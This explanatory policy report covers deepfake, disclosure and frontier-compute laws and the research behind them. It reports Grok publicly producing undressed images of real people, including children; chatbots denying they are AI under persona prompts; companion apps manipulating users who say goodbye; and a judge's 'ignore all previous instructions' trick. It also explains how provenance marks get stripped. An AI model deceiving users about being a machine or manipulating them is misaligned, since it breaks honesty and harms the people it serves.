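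The right would be part of the Copyright Act, but it is not really copyright. Karttunen (2026) explains in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a research note for the European Parliament, that copyright protects original works and that the rights in a photograph usually belong to the photographer, not the person in it. The Danish authorities say they don't intend to give citizens a new copyright.

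They mainly aim to get platforms to act. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user who reports illegal content must explain why it is illegal. The Danish right would make that easier, because a victim could write that the video is a realistic imitation of her and that she never agreed to it. The Danish culture ministry (Kulturministeriet) notes that platforms can be fined for ignoring such reports, but that content removed in Denmark can stay visible from other countries.

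The draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Justitia, a Danish think tank, worried that this would leave the protection for satire unclear, partly because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", according to a parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, accepts that the line will be hard to draw and expects the courts to draw it. In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), she describes seeing a photograph she had taken of herself turned into a video in which she appeared to speak, which she found a violation even if the video carried a satire label.

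The Danish law is well behind schedule. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's commentary, listed a proposed start date of March 31, 2026, and the later draft moved it to July 1. Stampe introduced a new bill on October 8 and hoped it would take effect at the new year. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill keeps the satire exemption and that exemption's limit for dangerous misinformation. As of early December, there were no reports that it had passed.

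### Labelling duties in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act and China's labelling rules mostly require companies and users to identify synthetic content, whether or not the person shown has agreed to it. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is synthetic. The duty also covers content that shows no real person, such as a picture of a teapot.

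Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The act's definition of a deepfake includes false images of real objects, places and events as well as people, so a convincing fake picture of a burning embassy would count. The disclosure requirement is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical works.

The act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who fakes a video of a classmate for his friends therefore generally does not have to disclose that it is fake, although an advertising agency that fakes a celebrity's endorsement does. Article 50 is only four months old, so there is little enforcement to judge it by.

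French law considers both consent and disclosure. The IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) explains that in France, sharing AI-made images or audio of a person without consent is a crime if the content is neither obviously artificial nor labelled as such. Labelling the content as AI-made can therefore be a complete defence. France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes, where a label protects the victim much less.

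China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. Companies that generate content must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, and must add a visible or audible label to types of content that could confuse the public. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If it is missing but the user has declared the content AI-made, or the file shows signs of it, platforms must tell viewers that the content is possibly or apparently synthetic. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

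China's system is more thorough than the EU's because a file that loses its label at one step may get another at the next. But it deliberately leaves a gap by allowing the generator's provider to give users a copy without a visible label if they ask for one and accept responsibility for labelling. The provider must keep a record of the request.

### How provenance marks work, and how people remove them

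A provenance mark shows where a piece of content came from. One kind is a signed record attached to the file, as in the industry standard C2PA. When a generator makes a picture, it computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the image data. It then writes a record containing the hash and the name of the program that made the picture, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the record.

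These records are hard to forge but easy to remove, because they are stored alongside the image data. Many websites strip them when re-encoding uploads to save space, and a screenshot creates a new file without a record. Most genuine photographs are also unsigned, so a missing record doesn't show whether a picture is genuine.

The other kind of mark, a statistical watermark, is in the content itself. Imagine a generator that divides a picture into 10,000 small blocks. A secret key tells it to make some blocks very slightly lighter than their neighbours and the others slightly darker, by too little for anyone to notice. In an unmarked picture about 5,000 blocks would match the key by chance, with a standard deviation of 50:

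√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50

If 5,500 blocks match, that is ten standard deviations above the number expected by chance, so the picture almost certainly carries the mark. Real systems typically use neural networks to place and find a more complicated pattern, but they also check for a signal that is very unlikely to occur by chance.

This watermark can survive a screenshot, because the screenshot copies the lighter and darker blocks. Heavy compression, added noise or a pass through another image generator can weaken it. If that processing removed nine-tenths of the extra matches, 5,050 blocks would still match, only one standard deviation above chance. About one in six unmarked pictures would score at least that high, so a detector set to flag this image would also flag many genuine photographs. A company can combine the two methods by using the watermark to point to a stored copy of the signed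 record, but this helps only while the watermark is readable.

Open models are a more basic problem. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it on their own computer and delete the code that adds the mark. Developers can try to train the watermark into the model, though a determined user may be able to train it out. Marks therefore work best on content from people who don't need to hide its origin. Someone who wants to pass off a fake, or to make nude pictures of a colleague, has a reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark.

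### What does an AI-specific law add?

Much of this conduct was illegal before deepfakes existed. A swindler who clones a daughter's voice to persuade her father to wire money commits fraud, just as a human mimic would. The Danish draft lists older laws that can apply to deepfakes, including those on identity theft, defamation, fraud and the use of people's images in advertising. In 1988, a US federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue over a car commercial in which one of her former backing singers imitated her voice.

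Such laws closely match the harm, and new software doesn't make them obsolete. Their main weakness is that they usually work slowly and apply only to the wrongdoer. In Denmark, victims of identity theft or defamation generally have to bring the prosecution themselves, and a court can order deletion under the Criminal Code when it convicts someone. A fraud case starts after the money is gone, and the caller may be in another country.

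Karttunen reports that some experts think Denmark's new right would add little and that better enforcement of existing law might do more. The new right may not make much more content illegal, since existing rules cover most of the worst cases, but it lets platforms decide faster. A moderator can't easily tell whether a video is defamatory, because that may depend on whether an accusation is true. It is simpler to decide whether the video is a realistic imitation that the person never agreed to, unless the uploader claims it is satire.

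Deepfake laws also cover harm without fraud, such as a forged nude that nobody uses to get money, and they can impose duties on companies that had no part in the wrongdoing. Laws can do most of this without singling out AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers real photographs as well as forgeries made with any software, and sets the same 48-hour deadline for all of them. Older rules can be expanded too. In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on updating its rule against impersonating governments and businesses, which isn't specific to AI, to address advertising practices that may spread impersonation scams.

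The duty to mark AI-generated content is different because it has to fall on whoever builds the generator. The FCC's ruling also shows that naming AI in a rule can be useful even when the rule prohibits nothing new. The ruling settled, at least for the FCC's own enforcement, whether a phrase in a 1991 statute covered a technology Congress had not foreseen.

### The Grok images

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs to show people in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Grok did so publicly, for pictures of both children and adults, according to the technology-policy blog Techdirt. Musk asked for a bikini picture of himself and called the result "perfect". As criticism grew, he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences".

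xAI was in the best position to prevent the harm. It owned X by then, so it controlled both the image generator and the platform where the pictures appeared, and it could make Grok refuse. In mid-January 2026, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act had not required xAI to do this. A bikini picture probably isn't an "intimate visual depiction", which in federal law means roughly nudity or sexual activity. Even with a nude image, prosecutors would have to show that somebody knowingly published it, and it isn't obvious who the publisher is when a chatbot posts a picture at a user's request. The Act's removal duty would not take effect for another four months. Even if it had been in force, a victim would have had to find each picture and request its removal, and X would only have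 had to look for identical copies, although Grok could have made a slightly different version in seconds.

A labelling duty would not have helped much either. The request often appeared directly above the picture, so viewers could see that it was fake, but the person in it was humiliated anyway. The ELVIS Act's rule on tools probably wouldn't apply, because producing unauthorized likenesses is not Grok's primary purpose. Denmark's draft fits the pictures better, since it requires neither nudity nor proof of harm, but it too would have helped a victim only after publication.

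Individual users were the first to face legal action. Techdirt reports that police arrested a number of people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X had reported them. Victims have sued xAI, arguing that it should be liable for the images, and xAI has sued a user. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations of X under general online-safety laws. These laws require large platforms to assess and reduce risks, which puts a duty on the company that could have prevented the harm. They do not depend on any definition of a deepfake.

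Minnesota's new law targets the tool by prohibiting "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Techdirt condemns such apps but considers the law badly drafted and far too broad. A ban like this can stop an image from being made, which none of the removal or labelling duties can do. But legislators have to distinguish a tool for undressing people from an ordinary image editor that somebody could misuse in the same way, which is harder than recognizing a harmful picture that already exists.

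## Do disclosure rules work in practice?

A disclosure rule can fail in three ways. The system may not disclose, people may not notice or believe the disclosure, or they may believe it and still come to the same harm. Most experiments test only one of these, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Do chatbots admit to being AI when someone asks?

A company can show users an on-screen notice that they are talking to an AI, or it can rely on the chatbot to say so. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) studied the second method in *Disclosure by Design*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They argue that a model should say it is AI whenever a user asks directly, because a company that builds on someone else's model can leave out the notice, and a phone call can't display one.

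The researchers wrote 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", and 35 system prompts, which are instructions a company gives a model before users interact with it. Five prompts contained only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. The other 30 gave the model a human identity, such as a 20-year-old man called Tom, and some of these included instructions never to break character or never to say that it was AI. The researchers ran every combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers for each of six text models. They also used six synthetic voices to ask the questions aloud to the two models that could process speech. They counted vague replies as failures to disclose.

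| Instruction to the model | How often it disclosed in text |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always, except for Hume's EVI |
| Be a particular person | Less than half the time for most models |
| Be that person and never break character | Less often still |
| Be that person and never say you are AI | Less than 1.5% of the time for every model |

With the helpful-assistant prompts, the models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba nearly always disclosed, while EVI, from the voice-AI company Hume, did so much less often. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text. EVI disclosed more often in voice with some prompts and less often with others. Two companies are too few to show whether voice systems generally disclose more or less often than text systems.

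The persona prompts were a severe test because they told the model "You are a man". A model that denied being AI was in a sense following instructions. A shop that calls its chatbot Sam and describes it as an assistant might see a smaller drop. The researchers also asked only one question per conversation, always in English, and stronger models have since replaced most of those they tested. Still, a company could break Washington's rule against chatbots that claim to be human just by writing a persona and not testing it.

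Adding a disclosure instruction to the prompt doesn't fix the problem. Gausen and colleagues began the prompts for GPT-4o and EVI with "Always disclose you are AI when asked", but when the rest of the prompt told the models to hide that they were AI, they disclosed it less than 25% of the time, and often never. The researchers suggest training models so that a system prompt can't override disclosure. The model's developer would have to do that training, whereas Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act places the disclosure duty on the provider of the finished system.

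### One model, two manners

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, measured how much a persona changes the impression a model makes. In their test, a judge spent five minutes texting with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games, played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online.

Every language model was instructed to convince the judge that it was human. Some were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had the persona and 36% of the time when it didn't. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 56% with the persona and 38% without. Judges picked ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

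Adding a paragraph of instructions doubled the rate at which people mistook GPT-4.5 for a human. The instructions did not change the model or its training compute, so a compute threshold would treat both versions the same.

The 36% doesn't measure how often people mistake an ordinary assistant for a person, because even the version without a persona was trying to pass as human. The 73% may also be a poor guide to daily life, where people aren't usually looking for a machine and might be easier to fool. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or used a trick such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. People who often used chatbots were not consistently better at spotting one. That supports the European Commission's view that a company can't skip the notice just because the public knows chatbots exist.

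### How often do platforms label synthetic posts?

People often depend on a platform to label AI-generated images and video. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in the summer of 2026. They collected 10,722 posts on subjects such as elections and public health, and experts examined 500 of them for deepfakes. The platforms had put their own AI label on only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

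The researchers also made content with ten popular AI tools and uploaded it. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, which should make detection easy. The platforms also commonly removed the signals afterwards, which makes it harder for anyone else to identify a copy.

These gaps don't necessarily mean that anyone broke the law. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels as one way for very large platforms to reduce serious risks, but does not strictly require them. The AI Act's deepfake rule exempts personal use, which may cover much of what appears on social media. The Act also gave generators already on the market four extra months, until early December 2026, to begin marking their output, so a new audit in 2027 would test the marking rule more fairly.

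### Do people notice and believe the label?

Experiments provide less evidence about whether people notice AI labels than about how labels affect belief, because researchers usually put the label where participants can hardly miss it. Labels on real products are easier to overlook. Gausen and colleagues point out that in January 2026 both Claude and the companion service Character.AI displayed their AI notices in small type, and that people tend to stop noticing warnings they see often. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2025 audit that found Instagram's AI labels missing from its web version.

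People usually believe a label they have read, at least on text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short argument for a public policy. Of those told that an AI model had written it, 94.6% believed this. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

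*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which some participants read, just before watching a deepfake, that the video was a known fake. Between 60% and 82% of them then agreed that it was. In the first experiment, fewer than half of those who agreed gave the warning as a reason, and more cited something in the video, such as a visual flaw. This is a little worrying because, as fakes improve, viewers will see fewer flaws and have only the warning to go on.

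### Does knowing reduce the influence?

In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the AI label made no detectable difference to persuasion. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, written by GPT-4o. The policies were ones few people have strong views about, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Support rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between people who saw an AI label and those who saw no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. If the label weakened the message at all, it probably did so by less than two points.

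Other studies have found somewhat different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which people found the same arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI than when they were labeled as coming from a human, especially a human expert.

It isn't obvious that a label should make an argument less convincing. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, and a sound argument for paying athletes is sound whoever wrote it. Their result is discouraging for anyone who hopes labels will make machine-written propaganda less persuasive, but it doesn't show that readers made a mistake.

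A faked confession is different, because someone who knows it is fake has no reason to count it as evidence. In the first two experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, participants watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The researchers made two versions of each video, a real recording of an actor and a deepfake. Some viewers read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. The table gives the share of viewers in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

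| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Official, real | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Influencer, real | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

When slot machine noise covered the official's confession, only 10% judged him guilty based on the video. The specific warning therefore removed a good part of the deepfake's influence, but far from all of it. About half of the viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

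Part of this influence may come from the experiment's set-up. The official existed only in the story, so a participant might reasonably have treated the video as a clue to what happened in it, despite the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Their groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people for each figure in the table. The result is good evidence that a warning doesn't remove all of a video's influence, but weaker evidence about how much would remain in a real scandal.

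The warnings also reduced belief in real videos. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by calling the recording a deepfake. The general warning lowered belief in the official's guilt without making viewers more likely to think the video was fake, which suggests that it caused a vague distrust. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend against general warnings and advise platforms to be certain that a video is fake before labeling it.

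### What labels do to everything else

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half mixed AI-generated images with genuine photographs. One group saw no labels. The others saw "AI-Generated" on the synthetic images, though for one of these groups some images were deliberately mislabelled.

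The labels helped slightly with the posts they were meant for. People rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image carried a label and 82.1% when it did not. But the groups that saw labels were less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with genuine photographs. Overall, these groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

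Participants seem to have read the label as a judgment about whether the claim was true, though it only describes how somebody made the picture. A real photograph of a flood in one country, posted as if it showed another, doesn't need an AI label and wouldn't get one.

Something similar happens with fact-checking. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), when only some posts carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. If it carries over to AI labels in ordinary use, the platforms' 33% coverage may lend unlabelled deepfakes some credibility that they wouldn't have in a feed with no labels.

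Labels can also penalize people who use AI honestly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people who disclosed using AI lost others' trust, whether or not those others already suspected it. In another experiment, described in the EEG paper, researchers showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans but told them that AI had written some of them. Readers trusted those profiles less, but only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Real websites usually have such a mixture, so a host who admits to using AI may lose bookings to one who doesn't. This gives people a reason not to comply with rules that rely on them to declare their own use of AI.

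### Humanlike design when everybody knows

Laws on companion chatbots assume that humanlike design affects people. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google Research that tested this assumption with 3,500 people. The researchers told every participant that they were talking to an AI, so the experiments show the effects of humanlike design after successful disclosure.

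In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Although they knew it was a chatbot, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it conscious to some degree. Asking directly about consciousness probably accounts for much of the second figure. When asked to explain in their own words what had seemed human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They talked about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

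The second study assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to different versions of the chatbot. The most machinelike version had a robot icon, replied quickly and kept to the facts. The most humanlike version had a human icon and a local first name, varied the timing of its replies, wrote informally, expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions.

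People rated the humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale and sent it more messages, but they did not trust it more. In a game with real stakes, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and they gave the two versions almost exactly the same amount. Results varied by country. Brazilians who used humanlike versions reported more trust and were more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that had the human icon and informal style without the added warmth. These national differences are tentative because there were only about 100 people per version in each country.

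The extra messages may matter more to legislators than the trust result, because companion laws are partly about people who can't stop talking to a chatbot. In this study, humanlike design kept people talking even though they knew they were talking to a machine. But a four-minute conversation about food preferences can't show whether anyone would become dependent, or how someone in distress would respond.

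What people noticed is also a problem for laws that target particular statements. New York's new law forbids a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is alive or has emotions. A chatbot could obey that rule completely and still seem human because it replies fluently and follows what the user means, qualities that also make it useful.

### Do reminders help people who are attached?

Some states require reminders during long conversations, but no controlled trial seems to have tested them on people already attached to a companion chatbot. The closest study is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on advice in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified.

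One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a line about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Most participants probably already knew they were using a chatbot, so the banner told them nothing new, but the same is true of most people who use companion apps. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to use it again. Neither warning reliably changed whether people thought they had been in the right or were willing to apologize and make amends, though a small effect is possible. The researchers also detected no difference across the banners in how understood and cared for people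 felt.

That last finding counts against reminders, since feeling understood is much of what a companion app offers. But the participants spoke to this chatbot only once and were not attached to it. The experiment also didn't test China's two-hour reminder, which might work by interrupting people.

Most research on companion apps has studied how they affect people, not what a disclosure notice would change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the results for the 183 participants. On average, the chatbot neither helped nor harmed their social lives. But people who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported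 larger effects on their relationships with other people. A reminder would have to reach the users who want more connection. It might help them most, or it might only hurt them to hear again that their companion isn't real.

### If feelings survive the truth, why disclose?

Valerie Bohn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, argues that disclosure can't be enough. In *The Illusion of Sentience*, she compares a humanlike chatbot to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Just as the lines still look unequal after we measure them, she says, people can know that a chatbot feels nothing and still respond as if it did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar point and coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that there must be a mind behind fluent language, by analogy with seeing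 faces in clouds.

The experiments give this some support. Participants who knew they were talking to a machine still found it humanlike, and viewers who knew a confession was fake still held it against the person. But the comparison with the illusion suggests a limit. A carpenter who sees the two lines as unequal can still cut the wood correctly because he trusts his ruler. People can likewise feel warmly towards a chatbot without acting on the feeling, and in the trust game they gave the friendlier chatbot no more points. The danger arises when they do act on it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which tried to manipulate users who said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. These tactics kept people talking longer.

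Bohn concludes that the law should limit unnecessary human traits, such as a voice assistant's sighs or yawns, and require some chatbots to break the illusion. She takes the second idea from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who interrupted his plays so that audiences would think about the action instead of getting lost in it. The plain banner had little effect in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, so such interruptions would need testing before a legislature required them.

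Disclosure lets people decide what they are taking part in, even if it doesn't change how they feel. Suppose a woman describes her divorce to a counsellor on a text line and learns a month later that the counsellor was a program. Even if the advice was good and she would have felt just as comforted had she known, she lost the chance to decide whether to tell a company's software about her marriage. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) discuss machines that look or sound human but are openly identified as machines. They see this design as an attempt at informed consent. They still count it as mild deception, but think it should be the standard for most uses.

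People can give this kind of consent only if they get the information in time. Gausen and colleagues want chatbots to answer truthfully when asked whether they are AI, but this protects only people who think to ask. They concede that it may not help a kidnapping scam victim who hears a relative's cloned voice and never suspects that it is a machine. An automatic notice at the start would cover more people, but a criminal would leave it out.

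Disclosure rules also make companies easier to hold to account, because a regulator can check whether a chatbot claims to be human by asking it a standard set of 20 questions and recording the answers. Proving that the chatbot made someone dependent could take months of records and an argument about what would have happened without it.

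## How do laws use training compute to pick out powerful models?

Laws on the most powerful AI models apply once a developer uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. This number doesn't depend on anyone's impression, unlike a chatbot's manner or a deepfake's realism.

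### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, software feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A simple rule gives the approximate number of operations, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

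C = 6 × N × D

For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

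That is almost four times the EU's threshold but less than 40% of California's. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only those parameters. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

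A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

### What counts as training?

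Developers usually keep training a model after the first large run. They fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to good results. The definition of a frontier model in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California act, counts the computation used in all these stages, and New York and Illinois use nearly the same words. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold even though neither stage would alone.

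The EU's count is also cumulative, and the Commission gives more detailed rules for it. Developers must include the compute they use to generate private training data. If a company generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the operations for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. It can also leave out the training of a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation), so the count misses compute that contributed to the smaller model's abilities.

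Other companies often adapt a model after its developer releases it. In the EU, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. California's act probably also excludes a small firm that adapts somebody else's finished model, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the act's threshold.

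### The case for compute

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted governments to set safety standards for highly capable models, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards. But dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers sometimes learn of them only after release. Anderljung and colleagues saw compute as an imperfect but practical boundary because developers know in advance how much they will use.

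Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using training compute because it is linked to ability. This link fits the formula because a model with more parameters can store more patterns, and more text gives it more to learn from. The Commission's related reason for using compute is that it combines size and data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second. If it averages half that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, or roughly 23,000 chips working for 100 days. Newer chips are faster, but a run of this size still needs a data centre, a lot of electricity and usually a supplier who knows about it. Heim and Koessler therefore count outside verification as an advantage of compute, since a regulator can check a developer's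 claims against a cloud company's records.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the same run would cost more than $110 million, which is why the threshold spares small developers. A university laboratory or a ten-person startup can tell without legal advice that it falls below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Tests of a model's abilities, rather than compute, would then determine what precautions its developer must take. The laws that followed mostly keep to this division. They use compute to decide who has duties, and many of those duties are to test for danger and report the results.

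### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold when no model on the market had crossed it, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Companies training or planning to train a model above the threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security, who held the model's parameters and how the model performed in adversarial safety tests. The order did not require models to meet a minimum level of safety.

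The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialized in biology. The later state laws have no separate threshold for biological models.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The following month xAI released Grok 3, which the Center for Data Innovation identifies as the first model to pass 10^26. So no company released a model above the order's main threshold while it was in force, though its reporting duties had applied during training.

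### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as subject to these duties on other grounds.

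A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. Since companies allocate computing power before a large run, this deadline can fall before training begins. In the notification, the developer must estimate the training compute to two significant figures and explain how it reached the estimate.

In the same notification, the developer can use test results, forecasts and details of the design to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because in the Commission's view the risk still exists and the developer still has to manage it. The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

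The argument gets easier to make as a model ages, because the model is compared with the most advanced models of the day. A developer that notified the Commission in December 2026 of a new model like Llama 3.1 405B could probably show that the model was well behind the leaders. But the Commission would weigh the model's training compute, nearly four times the threshold, against that argument.

A developer whose model stays in the class must:

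- test the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks throughout its life;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

These add to the duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely, such as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. For models that can generate language or turn text into images or video, the Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that the model is general-purpose. A weather model trained with 10^24 operations would not qualify, because it can do only one kind of task. The American state laws likewise cover only models with general abilities, which partly addresses Wang and colleagues' concern that a compute threshold would cover climate models.

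The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. The act caps the fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

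The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

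Every developer that crosses 10^26 training operations must publish a short report when it releases a new model, stating the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. "Large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a framework explaining how they test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, secure the model and decide whether to release it. They must follow it, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from models they use internally.

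Revenue is also a proxy, and it can be a poor measure of a company's resources. A startup with $2 billion from investors but few sales last year could train a model above the compute threshold and be subject only to the lighter duties.

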